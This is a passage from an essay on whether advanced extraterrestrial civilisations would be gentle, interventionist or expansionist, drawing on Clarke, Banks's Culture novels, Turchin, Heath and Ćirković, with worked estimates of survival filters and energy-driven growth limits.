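An equal mix at the start may also overstate the share of gentle species. Clarke thought that aggressive instincts inherited from "predatory apes" had made humans masters of the planet and propelled us into space. If that is typical, most species would be violent when they reached the dangerous period. Suppose that 80% are violent both at home and abroad, 15% are aggressive only abroad and 5% are gentle. With the same chances of survival as before, the gentle share would rise from 5% to 14%, but six out of seven survivors would still be dangerous to meet.

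This matters only if species can be peaceful at home and aggressive abroad, and Turchin gives a good reason to think they can. He agrees that a person's chance of being killed by another person has fallen greatly over the last few thousand years. He thinks this happened because people learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence inside each group. Wars between groups grew bigger but killed a smaller share of the population. A band of 100 people that loses one member a year to fighting loses 1% of its population, while a state of ten million that loses 10,000 a year loses only 0.1%, even though far more people die.

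So a falling death rate doesn't mean people have become kinder to outsiders. Turchin adds that wars between culturally distant peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide than wars between similar ones. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans, and propagandists overcome this by persuading them that the enemy isn't human. No one would need persuading that extraterrestrials aren't human. He expects that extraterrestrials, if they evolved under selection pressures like ours, would have few scruples about exterminating us either.

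That condition matters because human history is a sample of one species. But the mechanism depends on competition between groups, in which those whose members work well together succeed, and little of that seems peculiar to humans.

Clarke's essay contains some support for this, though he doesn't say so. He thought the arrival of aliens would quickly end any wars on Earth, and he recalled André Maurois's suggestion that the way to secure peace was to fake a threat from space. If fear of outsiders can unite a planet, a species might be peaceful at home partly because it is hostile abroad. Clarke also mentions ants, termites and bees, whose societies subordinate the individual more completely than any human dictator has imagined. An intelligent species organised like this might have no conflict within a colony and still be merciless to outsiders.

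Tyrannies could also pass the filter. Clarke jokes about a malicious broadcast that teaches children to work with uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enriching uranium. If the means of destroying a civilisation became that easy to acquire, a gentle majority could not keep it safe, because one angry person could destroy it. A government that watched everybody might then be likelier to survive than a free society, and Sagan's limits would also be in force on its planet. Adding 100 such tyrannies to the table, with the same 50% chance, lowers the gentle share of survivors to 31%.

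Even a strict filter stops working well once a species has spread to many worlds. If each inhabited world had an independent 90% chance of destroying itself, a species on one planet would survive one time in ten. With ten worlds, at least one would survive about 65% of the time, and with a hundred the species would almost certainly continue. The worlds wouldn't be fully independent, since a war could spread between them, but the light years separating them would help to contain it. At best, then, we can infer from the filter what a species was like when it left home. Clarke thought that some civilisations might be millions of years old, which leaves plenty of time for their descendants to become worse without dying out.

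### Foreigners on the same planet

Clarke could reply that the two things the table separates are connected while a species still lives on one planet, with its foreigners within missile range. If the species tends to see culturally distant peoples as vermin, it will see some of its own members that way, and they will have nuclear weapons too. The trait that Turchin fears would be deadly long before the species met any aliens. Species that survived would have had to learn to live with people who worshipped other gods and spoke other languages, which is reasonable practice for meeting aliens.

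This is a good reply. If aggression towards outsiders is as deadly as general violence, both aggressive types have a 10% chance of survival. Starting from equal numbers of each type, 71% of the survivors would then be gentle.

A species could get round this in at least two ways, though. One is to have no foreigners left by the time its weapons become dangerous. If a single empire had conquered the Earth before 1900 and absorbed everyone, humans could have entered the nuclear age united without having learned to tolerate anybody, and any foreigners they met after that would have been in space.

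Rivals might also survive because they fear one another. When Clarke wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided nuclear war for nearly two decades while each had the means to retaliate. A species that survives this way learns caution towards equals, but it doesn't learn how to treat those who can't hit back, and a young civilisation couldn't hit back against one a million years older. Clarke's reply is therefore most convincing for species that reached the dangerous period divided and got through it by learning tolerance, and nobody knows how common such species are.

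### Does gentleness help a species survive?

Clarke ends with the more hopeful suggestion that gentleness and tolerance may prove to have the greatest survival value once we move out among the stars, though he admits that this looks like "a denial of all past history".

Clarke's essay suggests that a species that picks fights with much stronger neighbours won't last long. In his scenarios, humans usually start the trouble. He cites Robert Ardrey, who argued that much human and animal behaviour comes from an instinct to defend territory. Clarke predicts that if harmless visitors settled a frozen moon of Jupiter, angry voices would call it sacred soil and retired generals would reach for their lasers. In another scenario, the aliens only watch us, until humans become so exasperated at being ignored that they resort to nuclear bombs. The aliens then either go home or take steps to "abate the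 nuisance".

But this is a reason for weak species to be gentle. If civilisations differ in age by millions of years, one side in almost any meeting will be far stronger than the other and will have little to fear from being cruel. It might still worry that an even stronger civilisation was watching. In his last sentence, Clarke warns humans that strange eyes and minds may already be turned on Earth, and the warning could apply just as well to a civilisation that thought it was the oldest in the neighbourhood. How far the worry restrains a civilisation depends on how seriously it takes the possibility, and a million years without seeing anybody might make it careless.

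Peaceful habits could even make a species dangerous. Grey, a commenter on Turchin's essay, broadly shared Clarke's optimism but thought of two exceptions. A species might be so non-violent that it became paranoid about all others and sabotaged or destroyed them. Or a peaceful species might create warriors or killer robots to fight for it, then lose control of them.

Clarke's appeal for gentleness also goes beyond self-interest. He wants us to learn to live with all the intelligent creatures on this planet. He condemns the slaughter of the blue whale, which has a larger brain than ours but can't retaliate. He objects that "we do not know what kind of entity we are really destroying", which is a reason to protect whales only if minds are worth protecting for their own sake.

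### Reverence in Clarke's novels

Clarke gave that attitude to some of his most powerful aliens. SF Encyclopedia notes that humanity in his fiction reaches out like a child to a universe that may treat it as a godlike parent would, or with "cool indifference". Such guardians include the Overlords, who govern Earth in *Childhood's End*, and the makers of the black monolith in the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

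The monolith's makers have explored the galaxy and found nothing more precious than mind, so they encourage it wherever it might appear. Clarke compares them to farmers who sow, sometimes reap, and sometimes, dispassionately, have to weed.

On Earth, their monolith teaches a band of starving man-apes to use tools. The man-apes learn to kill pigs for food, and later they kill a leopard and then the leader of a rival band. By the makers' standards the intervention is a success, because the man-apes' descendants eventually reach the Moon.

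The sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), has a clearer case of weeding. The monoliths turn Jupiter into a small star, which warms its moon Europa and gives the creatures in Europa's ocean a chance to become intelligent. The change destroys the life floating in Jupiter's clouds. The monoliths sacrifice these floating creatures without malice, because the Europans have a better chance of developing intelligence and the monoliths can't favour both.

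Reverence for mind is therefore compatible with destroying particular species, and might sometimes demand it. Suppose one form of life has a 10% chance of producing intelligence, another has a 40% chance, and only one can survive. Someone who wants as many minds as possible will choose the second. Even an intelligent species wouldn't necessarily be safe, since an overseer would see a species that threatened several others as a weed. Clarke's whales show how this could apply to humans. An overseer who revered mind and believed that blue whales had it would have had a strong reason to act against us in 1968.

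To protect a particular species, a civilisation would have to value that species, or its individual members, in a way that benefits to others couldn't simply outweigh. A rule against interfering is one way to provide this protection. In *The Songs of Distant Earth* (1986), human starfarers follow a rule against settling worlds that already have life, partly because such life might one day become intelligent. They mainly try not to destroy the chances of mind developing, whereas the monolith's makers try to increase the amount of mind in the galaxy.

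The people who follow the rule are refugees of the kind Clarke worried about in 1970. SF Encyclopedia describes the novel as a quiet account of a meeting between one of the last ships to leave a doomed Earth and an isolated human colony. The ship stops at the colony's planet, Thalassa, a pleasant ocean world, to collect ice for its shield. Some of the crew want to stay, but the ship goes on to a lifeless planet that will take far more work to make habitable.

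Thalassa has native life, including large sea creatures that may be developing intelligence, so the earlier colonists would have stayed away if they had followed the rule. Following it requires a long voyage and generations of labour from the refugees, which is more than Banks's Culture gives up by leaving wild planets alone. But Clarke gives them a lifeless world to settle, so they never have to choose between the rule and survival.

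## Can a benevolent civilisation still be a conqueror?

Clarke's refugees protect other species by keeping away from them, but this isn't always kind. If the people of some planet kept slaves, visitors with a strict rule against interfering would do nothing to free them. Banks's Culture has no such rule, and in *Childhood's End* (1953) Clarke imagined aliens who end war and cruelty on Earth by ruling it. Both writers therefore described kind civilisations that impose themselves on others.

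### How the Culture treats its neighbours

Contact, the Culture's department for dealing with other civilisations, finds and studies them, then decides whether to act. Banks describes Contact as no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful state. Contact's covert arm, Special Circumstances, does work that the Culture's principles would normally rule out. The New Atlantis quotes an agent in *Use of Weapons* (1990) who says Special Circumstances deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. When her companion objects that this sounds like an excuse for bad behaviour, she concedes that it may be one.

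In *The Player of Games* (1988), a vast, complicated game holds the Empire of Azad together, and the social order collapses after a Culture agent beats the emperor at it. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Contact decides that a rigid caste system is holding back a species called the Chelgrians and secretly starts a movement for equality. Billions die in the civil war that follows, and the Culture admits what it did.

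Banks told Roberts that the Culture always had to be able to prove, with statistics, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered without permission. He called the Chelgrian war a nearly unique kind of mistake and said the lesson would make later interventions more cautious. In his novella "The State of the Art", the Culture visits Earth in 1977 and leaves it alone as a control to compare with the worlds it helps.

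A record like this can be good overall and still include a catastrophe. Suppose 99 interventions each save 100 million lives, and the hundredth starts a war that kills five billion people. The programme saves a net 4.9 billion lives. That is a strong argument for having a Contact, but nobody in the hundredth society agreed to take the risk. A tally of lives also leaves out whatever a people loses when outsiders secretly redirect its history.

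The Culture fought openly against the Idirans, a religious empire that set out to "calm, integrate and instruct" other species under its god. In *Why the Culture Wins*, an essay on Banks's novels, the philosopher Joseph Heath stresses how lopsided the war was. The Idirans tried to hold everything they took, while the Culture had no capital or frontier to defend and could move or abandon even its Orbitals. It spent the first phase retreating while it built warships. The war caused 851.4 billion casualties, more than a hundred times the present population of Earth.

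Heath thinks the Idirans were fighting to preserve their faith and the Culture its belief in its good works, because these gave them purpose, rather than to avoid annihilation. The Peace faction did not accept that this justified a war. Long afterwards, millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and some entire star systems remained separate from the majority. Their people had grown up with the same comforts and much the same values, yet they disagreed about whether a good society may use force. That disagreement could remain even if every civilisation became kind.

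### Peace without liberty

In *Childhood's End*, alien ships appear all over the world, and a voice on every radio frequency announces that Karellen is now Supervisor for Earth. His people, the Overlords, govern through Rikki Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They impose a world state and forbid space travel, but they rarely need force. When one country fires a nuclear missile at a ship, they ignore the attack. They stop cruelty to animals by making everyone at a bullfight feel the bull's pain.

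Under the Overlords, ignorance, disease, poverty and fear almost disappear. *Utopian Wasteland* (Cox-Strong, 2024) also describes what people lose. Few scientists do original work, because it seems futile to look for secrets the Overlords probably uncovered ages ago, and creative art nearly ends along with conflict. Alexander Wainwright, who leads the opposition, concedes to Stormgren that the Overlords have brought security, peace and prosperity, but objects that "they have taken our liberty."

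In *The Overlord's Burden*, Matthew Candelaria reads Clarke's *Childhood's End* as a defence of the British Empire. The Overlords rule through existing institutions, as British officials often did, and Karellen calls himself a civil servant carrying out "a colonial policy". The narrator compares thoughtful humans to an educated Indian under British rule. Candelaria argues that Clarke makes the rulers so noble that every objection to them seems foolish.

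The ending gives the objectors a better case. The Overlords serve the Overmind, a vast collective intelligence, and must keep humanity safe until human children can join it. The children merge into a single mind and eventually consume the Earth, and the old human race dies out. Karellen says that humanity was approaching an abyss that few species cross without help, and he may be right. But the Overlords conceal their purpose for generations, so people who approve of the Golden Age aren't giving informed consent.

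The Overlords took control of Earth against the will of everyone who shared Wainwright's objection. That makes them conquerors, however good their intentions.

### How a culture might conquer without armies

Heath suspects that the Culture conquers other societies by taking over their ways of life rather than their land. He begins by arguing that cultures serve practical purposes. A society under constant military threat celebrates martial virtues, while an industrial society with strict working hours prizes punctuality. For most of history, a culture spread largely because its institutions made a society rich or powerful, and other societies then copied the culture or had it imposed on them by force. He cites Rome and Han China, whose cultures spread with their effective systems of government.

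Heath argues that over the past century, almost every country has accepted the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state. These institutions solve many of the old problems in much the same way everywhere, so American, Japanese and European cultures no longer differ much in practical usefulness, but they can still differ in how well they spread. Heath borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture that people copy from one another much as organisms copy genes. A chain letter, for example, can spread without benefiting anyone who forwards it, as long as it persuades enough people to send it on.

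Heath sees the same difference between belief systems. Chinese fleets reached Africa in the 15th century, found nothing of interest and went home. European ships carried priests, who stayed because they saw millions of souls in need of salvation.

Banks's future takes this trend to its limit. Machines provide for everyone, and drones that follow murderers around replace the criminal justice system. Once practical problems no longer constrain cultures, Heath expects the most contagious one to win. The friend who introduced him to the Culture compared it to the street dogs of Thailand. She said that if you release dogs of any breed there, their descendants all look alike within a couple of generations. In this comparison, the Culture is the type to which every civilisation reverts.

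On this reading, Contact is how the Culture reproduces. It helps the "good guys" in each society, which in practice means the side that shares the Culture's values, including its belief in rights for intelligent machines. The Culture's citizens need Contact too. They can choose almost anything about their lives, so no choice seems to matter much, and bringing freedom to others gives them a purpose. Heath concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself". He compares it to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who forcibly absorb the species they meet, but notes that the Culture believes it is only helping.

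### Does the most contagious culture win?

The Idiran war is awkward for Heath's premise. Technology had ended scarcity inside the Culture, but the Culture still had to convert its industry to war and build a fleet. Its charm would not have stopped the Idirans if it had been unable to arm itself. Technology can solve a society's problems with nature without solving its problems with rivals. As long as rivals can still fight, a culture that organises its defence well has an advantage, even if it is dull.

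Birth rates are another practical constraint. One reader of Heath's essay commented that if the Culture's way of life discourages having children, groups that reject it will eventually outnumber everyone else, and "the Amish take over". Another replied that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' values. If most of them prefer the Culture, large families elsewhere supply it with recruits. A culture with few children can therefore last only if it keeps converting children raised in other cultures.

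Heath's conclusion about the Culture's purpose doesn't follow even if he is right about how it spreads. Parental love presumably became common because it helped genes spread, but parents don't love their children for the sake of their genes. Contact's agents may likewise want to end slavery because it is terrible, even if cultures that produce such people spread further than others. Another reader pointed out that nearly every society tries to pass on its way of life, so by this standard most of them resemble the Borg.

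An attractive culture can erase another without forcing anybody. Suppose 10% of the people who still follow their old ways adopt a neighbour's in each generation, and none go back. After 20 generations, only about 12% still follow the old ways. Those who remain may have lost their theatres and most of the people who spoke their language, although every convert chose freely. Turchin uses "ethnocide" for the more or less complete replacement of one culture by another, but his example is the European takeover of the Americas, which involved enslavement and massacre. The loss in the imaginary case is real, but it isn't conquest, because the neighbour hasn't taken control of anybody.

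The Culture influences other societies through covert intervention as well as attraction. Horza, who fights for the Idirans in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is tired of hearing people say in hushed, envious tones that life is more fun in the Culture. But not everyone feels that way, and Contact acted secretly against Azad and the Chelgrian caste system because powerful people in those societies would have resisted the changes it wanted. Heath's charge of conquest fits these operations much better than the Culture's popularity.

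Banks denies that the Culture is trying to copy itself. It generally doesn't encourage immigration, which looks "too much like a disguised form of colonialism". Contact tries not to draw away a society's most talented people or turn it into a miniature Culture. Still, Beychae, a character in *Use of Weapons*, suspects that "they want other people to be like them", and that the Culture believes machines should run every civilisation. Marain, the Culture's language, is similarly ambiguous. Banks told Roberts that its designers wanted it to be free from cultural bias but also to encourage rational and even humane thinking, and he admitted that it was therefore not really neutral.

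A good test would be a peaceful, prosperous society that refused to recognise machines as persons. Heath says Special Circumstances would try to stop people with that view from becoming the dominant faction. The Culture would then tolerate variety only within limits it had set. Those limits might be good, since a conscious machine without rights could be a slave, but the society would not have chosen them.

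### Why are the Minds kind?

So far the case for trusting Contact has depended on the Minds' good character. The blogger Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, deliberately reads Banks against his apparent intentions and believes the Culture's claims about itself only where events in the novels confirm them. He notes that the books sometimes explain the Minds' benevolence by saying they are too clever to be otherwise. But the books also contain superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share the Minds' values, so intelligence alone can't be the explanation.

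Novels can't tell us how real superintelligences would behave. But because of the objection, no one can use the Minds to illustrate intelligence leading to kindness. The objection is also consistent with Banks's own essay, in which the Culture's AIs design their successors to have particular desires.

Boris the Brave goes further and argues that the Culture has value lock-in, meaning that it has permanently fixed the values of its founding Minds. His evidence is that the Culture destroys the rare Mind that goes rogue, which gives the others a reason to behave or leave. This seems too strong, because the Peace faction left over a basic moral question and nobody destroyed it. If he is right, though, the Culture is kind because its founders were, and a civilisation with crueller founders could use something like Contact to make other societies cruel.

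Boris the Brave also calls Special Circumstances a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents more effective than the people it employs. He doesn't accept Banks's need for human characters as an explanation. Within the fiction, employing people it doesn't need would fit Heath's view that interference partly serves the Culture's need for a purpose.

### Visitors who care about everyone

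Other benevolent visitors might have priorities we would like less. Turchin describes two possibilities. In the milder one, aliens find it ridiculous that almost half of humanity lives on less than $2.50 a day, and they impose a severe redistribution of income on the whole world. Many of the poorest people would presumably be delighted, so humanity would have no single will for the visitors to respect or override. In the worse one, the aliens cut the human population to 500 million. That would be harder to defend to anyone here, since it would remove about 15 of every 16 people now alive.

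*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) distinguishes selfish civilisations from universalist ones. A selfish civilisation values only its own lives, welfare and so on for their own sake. A universalist civilisation values these things equally wherever they occur and tries to produce as much of them as possible. It would be impartial towards us, so if it valued lives and could support more of them by using our resources for others, it might destroy us.

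Visitors who valued civilisations for their own sake would normally want ours to survive. But they might notice how quickly we are changing the Earth's atmosphere, conclude that we will expand just as destructively through the galaxy, and strike while we are still easy to stop. They wouldn't need to be confident that we were dangerous, because if they thought there was even a 1% chance that humans would eventually destroy 200 other civilisations, sparing us would lead to an expected loss of two civilisations, while destroying us would mean the certain loss of one.

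Baum and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is, and they give reasons for optimism too. Like Clarke, they think uncooperative civilisations may not last long. Civilisations that grow too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse, so those we meet could be the ones that learned to use resources sustainably. They would need ours less. But a civilisation that had looked after ecosystems for a million years might also be the most appalled by what we have done to ours.

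The distinction between selfish and universalist is harder to apply to the Culture. Baum and colleagues list the drive to spread one's beliefs among the selfish motives for harming humanity. The Culture spreads its beliefs, and doing so makes its citizens feel useful, but it also cares about the people it helps. Its motives are mixed, like those of many human missionaries and aid workers.

### When intervention isn't conquest

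Defenders of the Culture can say that its aims differ from a conqueror's. It is materially self-sufficient and doesn't live off the societies it changes. Banks admitted to Roberts that at its worst it resembles "the lady of the manor" taking bread to the villagers. But he added that the lady's family may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did nothing to cause the suffering it relieves. He also said that the Culture has put off Subliming, or leaving the material universe for a higher existence, because it thinks leaving would be selfish while there is still good to do.

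Many conquerors have sincerely believed that their aims were good, so good aims alone don't show that an intervention isn't conquest. The Idirans, for example, thought they were improving other species. The defence is stronger when it appeals to consent. A government that is massacring a minority doesn't speak for the victims when it refuses outside help, and they would probably welcome rescue. Outsiders can take control from the killers for long enough to stop the massacre, then leave, without taking control of the society.

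Secrecy weakens this defence. Low-caste Chelgrians might well have wanted equality, but they couldn't weigh it against the risk of civil war while Contact hid its part in the movement. Sometimes secrecy may be the only way to help, since an open offer could provoke the rulers into killing more people. The interveners must then guess what the victims would choose, and the Chelgrian war shows that even the Minds can guess badly.

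A society should also be able to refuse further help. The Culture lets its own dissenters leave, including the whole Peace faction, although Contact keeps watch on individuals who join less advanced civilisations. The Overlords confine humans to Earth, and nobody can vote them out. A Culture intervention falls between these cases, because a society can keep its independence afterwards but can hardly refuse an influence it hasn't detected, and Contact could always come back.

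A strict rule against interference would avoid these problems but would abandon the victims. The opposite policy, helping wherever it does the most good, could justify secretly remaking half the galaxy. A kind civilisation might reasonably choose something in between, and two equally kind civilisations might choose differently.

Forecasters therefore have to distinguish kindness from non-interference, because a change that makes one more likely can make the other less likely. An indifferent civilisation would probably leave a distant tyranny alone, while a compassionate one would be tempted to overthrow it. Banks and Clarke give reasons to think that starfaring societies would rarely seize inhabited worlds for land or treasure, but those reasons don't apply to a civilisation that takes over a world to end the suffering there.

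## Does abundance remove the reasons to expand?

A rich civilisation that had no use for other people's worlds might still spread to empty ones. In *Against the Empire* (2008), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković makes the fullest scholarly case that such a civilisation would mostly stay at home. He intends the argument to apply to both aliens and our distant descendants.

### The empire-state and the city-state

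Ćirković contrasts two models, which he admits are oversimplified. An empire-state spreads from star to star, using resources over a huge volume and steadily increasing its population. A city-state stays compact and tries to do more with what it has, above all by computing more efficiently. It limits its size partly because signals between distant parts arrive late, carry less information and pick up noise. Ćirković still expects a city-state to watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, much as ancient Greek cities kept spies and scouts abroad.

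He also allows a city-state to fetch material from neighbouring planetary systems instead of settling them. That counts as expansion, so both models include some expansion and differ in how far it goes.

### Would machine minds still want to spread?

Ćirković assumes that advanced civilisations become postbiological, with members who live as software or in machine bodies. Living things spread because natural selection favoured ancestors that had many offspring and filled every available habitat. Software minds could copy themselves easily, would have no genes to pass on and would face no hungry competitors, so he expects them to lose the urge to spread. He finds it odd that futurists who explain human behaviour by evolution still expect minds no longer shaped by it to pursue "the same old, biological, Darwinian aims and goals".

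But a drive can persist after it has lost its function. People with reliable contraception still want sex, and the first uploaded minds would presumably be copies of people who wanted children and land. They could edit out those desires, but would do so only if they wanted to.

Ćirković also thinks religious fervour and a feeling of moral superiority are unlikely to drive advanced civilisations, but he gives no reason. Banks's Culture is a difficult case for his view, since it has everything it needs and still sends out Contact.

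Ćirković suggests replacing the biological drives with the Intelligence Principle, the historian of science Steven Dick's idea that cultures evolve mainly by maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence. A civilisation guided by this principle might have no interest in conquest, but it would almost always have a use for more computers.

### Cost, ethics, tyranny and history

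Ćirković doubts that travel between the stars will ever take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude nearly the opposite, calculating that a civilisation with command of its star could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. A thousand-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much kinetic energy as a Sun-like star emits in a millionth of a second. Even if launching and stopping the ship took a million times more energy, the destination star would emit that much in about a second.

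Ćirković is more convincing about the resources that conquest consumes. If somebody already lives at the destination, a coloniser has to fight a war, and an arms race takes resources that both sides would rather use for something else. He thinks Spain and Portugal clearly lost more from their empires than they gained.

Ćirković's ethical argument is that colonists would ruin alien biospheres. NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid even a small risk of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa, and widespread settlement would do far more damage. Ćirković accepts that a species might have an excuse if its survival depended on expanding, but he thinks a civilisation that can live as a city-state has none. This is a good reason to leave living worlds alone, but it predicts restraint only if the civilisation already cares about alien life, and it gives no reason to leave lifeless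 asteroids alone.

He also fears that the fleets and armies of an empire could turn on its own citizens, although he claims only a slight advantage for the city-state here. The advantage might go the other way, because Cockell's worry about despots who control the air supply applies best to compact societies, where nobody can get far away. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, share Crawford's doubt that one government could rule many stars, and expect a widely scattered species to become many separate cultures. The empire-state model combines expansion with central control, but expanding over such distances tends to weaken that control. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly predicts that successful expansion would be scattered, quiet and mostly the work of machines, with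 little resemblance to a human empire.

Ćirković calls his arguments from human history the "admittedly weakest". City-states have flourished from Greece to Mayan Mexico, while he counts no more than two dozen empires. But this count gives Rome the same weight as a small town. Some city-states also expanded. Athens had an empire, which he discusses, and many Greek cities planted colonies around the Mediterranean. He concedes that history is equally weak evidence for the opposite view. He adds that astronomers have seen no galactic empires, though that could have several explanations.

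### How long could one star last?

Some writers on extraterrestrial life have argued that every old civilisation must eventually migrate because its star will die. Ćirković replies that a civilisation could draw energy from the gravity of a stellar remnant, the dense object that a dead star leaves behind. Matter speeds up as it falls towards the remnant, and the civilisation could collect the energy released when the matter stops. He says that at least ten times more energy is available this way than from fusion in stars, which turns less than 1% of their mass into usable energy.

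Stars are wasteful. A Sun-like star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime, according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

The energy available from gravity depends on the stellar remnant. Matter that falls onto an object of mass *M* and radius *R* releases a fraction of its mass-energy roughly equal to *GM*/*Rc*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For a typical neutron star this is about 17%, which more than supports Ćirković's figure. The Sun will become a white dwarf, and for a white dwarf the size of the Earth the fraction is only about 0.01%. A civilisation in the Solar System would have to move to a denser remnant, or take the Sun apart and fuse its hydrogen in reactors. Fusing all of it would yield about seven times as much energy as the Sun will otherwise radiate.

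Suppose a civilisation turned 10% of the Sun's mass into usable energy. Without expanding, it could then use energy as fast as the Sun now emits it for about 1.5 trillion years, more than a hundred times the present age of the universe.

This assumes that demand doesn't grow. Humanity now uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. If our use grew by 1% a year, we would use up the same 10% of the Sun's mass in about 5,400 years. Using all of the mass would give us only another 230 years.

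### Why fast growth has to stop

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps growing by a fixed percentage, may be unsustainable for any civilisation. A society that uses resources faster than its surroundings supply them must eventually slow down or collapse. They cite Easter Island as a probable case of collapse and the !Kung San of the Kalahari as a people who never grew exponentially. They think civilisations that last are likely to grow slowly.

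Moving into space doesn't remove the limit, because nothing travels faster than light. After *t* years, a civilisation can have reached only the stars within *t* light years, and their number grows with the cube of *t*. Demand that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) gives the density of stars near the Sun as 0.14 per cubic parsec, where a parsec is 3.26 light years. The comparison of supply and demand below uses that density and assumes that a civilisation already needs the whole output of one star and that its ships leave in every direction at the speed of light.

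| Years since departure | Stars needed | Stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1,000 | 720,000 |
| 700 | 1 million | 5.8 million |
| 1,050 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
| 1,400 | 1.1 trillion | 46 million |

Demand overtakes supply after about 800 years, and by the last row the civilisation needs about ten times as many stars as the galaxy contains. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since even at 0.1% a year, demand would pass a hundred billion stars after about 25,000 years.

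Mullan and Haqq-Misra also consider a population that settles new space only as fast as it grows. If the edge of a sphere of radius *R* moves outwards at speed *v*, the volume inside grows at a rate of 3*v*/*R*. Since *v* can't exceed the speed of light, *c*, settlement can keep up with a growth rate *g* only out to a radius of 3*c*/*g*, or 150 light years at 2% a year. For recent human growth rates of roughly 1%, Mullan and Haqq-Misra put the limit at 70 to 100 parsecs and calculate that humanity would reach it between about 2900 and 3400.

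Heat might stop growth on a planet even sooner, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that energy use growing by 1% a year would overheat a planet within about a thousand years. If humanity's energy use grew at that rate for that long, we would release more than twice as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam think a species might avoid this by cutting growth to almost zero. But it might also move its industry elsewhere, and Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, note that waste heat could drive a civilisation to spread.

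These limits apply to the speed of growth, and a civilisation can expand without growing fast. Likavčan (2025) overlooks this in *The Grass of the Universe* when he takes the sustainability argument to rule out civilisations that colonise solar systems or galaxies. He expects lasting societies to keep their economies steady or shrinking, but a society with a steady economy can still build ships. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that a slow-growing humanity could colonise space.

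Wright and colleagues develop this objection by arguing that colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet, so an end to crowding would be no reason to stop launching them. One successful ship from each colony every 10,000 years would keep settlement going even if the population of every mature colony stayed level. Sustainable societies might even spread further than reckless ones, because they would survive long enough to keep sending ships. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis discuss scenarios for the next thousand years, and in one of them people draw on resources from Venus to Neptune while using only a third more energy than today.

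### Why kind civilisations might expand too

Even if machine minds lost every biological urge to spread, they would have instrumental reasons to gather resources, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, points out that once a civilisation's technology reaches its physical limits, it can increase its capabilities only by using more resources. This is a problem for a city-state, which responds to shortages by becoming more efficient, because at technological maturity it would have little efficiency left to gain.

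In a later paper, Ćirković and his colleagues also assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources", including happiness and knowledge. This greatly weakens the argument from motive in his earlier essay, although a civilisation might have other reasons to stay compact.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the claim that most goals favour the same means. He considers an agent with randomly chosen desires and concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that gain it resources. He does find that it will tend to preserve its desires and leave less to chance. His argument is a good reason not to treat the pursuit of resources as a law of nature. But a civilisation's goals are not random, and many of the goals people care about, such as curing diseases or raising happy children, take materials and energy.

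The researcher Carl Shulman compares two civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for a flourishing life, want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians might seem likely to fall behind, since making people happy takes resources that the Locusts would use to build more ships.

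Shulman argues that they would barely fall behind, because they could spread first and create the happy lives later. Their probes would only need an extra instruction about what to do after the expansion. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. An observer who saw only the expansion would struggle to tell the civilisations apart.

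The comparison depends on the Eudaimonians wanting there to be as many happy people as possible, so that every empty star system seems to them a missed opportunity. Someone who wants existing people to be happy, but sees no need to create more, could look after everyone at home without expanding.

### Which goals could a civilisation satisfy at home?

Some goals can be fully satisfied, and others can always use more.

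| Goal | Resources it could use | Reason to spread far |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort for a population of fixed size | A small part of one planetary system | None |
| A closely connected culture or shared mind | As much as fast signals can link | None, since distance gets in the way |
| Survival | Several star systems | Limited |
| As much knowledge as possible | No clear limit | Strong, if slow messages are acceptable |
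| As many happy lives as possible | No limit | Strong |

Ćirković's argument is strongest if a civilisation wants comfort, because by Banks's figures thirty trillion people could be housed using less than half the matter of one Earth. A civilisation that wants a shared culture also has reason to stay close together, since people a thousand light years apart would wait two thousand years for a reply. On a larger scale, Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation that values knowledge shared among all its members gains little from colonies it can no longer contact, whereas happiness or beauty in a distant galaxy is worth just as much to a civilisation that values it wherever it occurs.

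Even a contented civilisation has some reason to spread, because spreading improves its chance of survival. When the website Centauri Dreams summarised Ćirković's paper in 2008, one reader replied that any culture would want insurance against a disaster that could destroy all of it. Suppose each settled system has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given period. With two systems, the chance of losing everything is one in 10,000, and with five it is one in ten billion. After that, more systems add very little safety, so a handful of colonies is enough for this purpose. A civilisation that feared a powerful rival might want many more.

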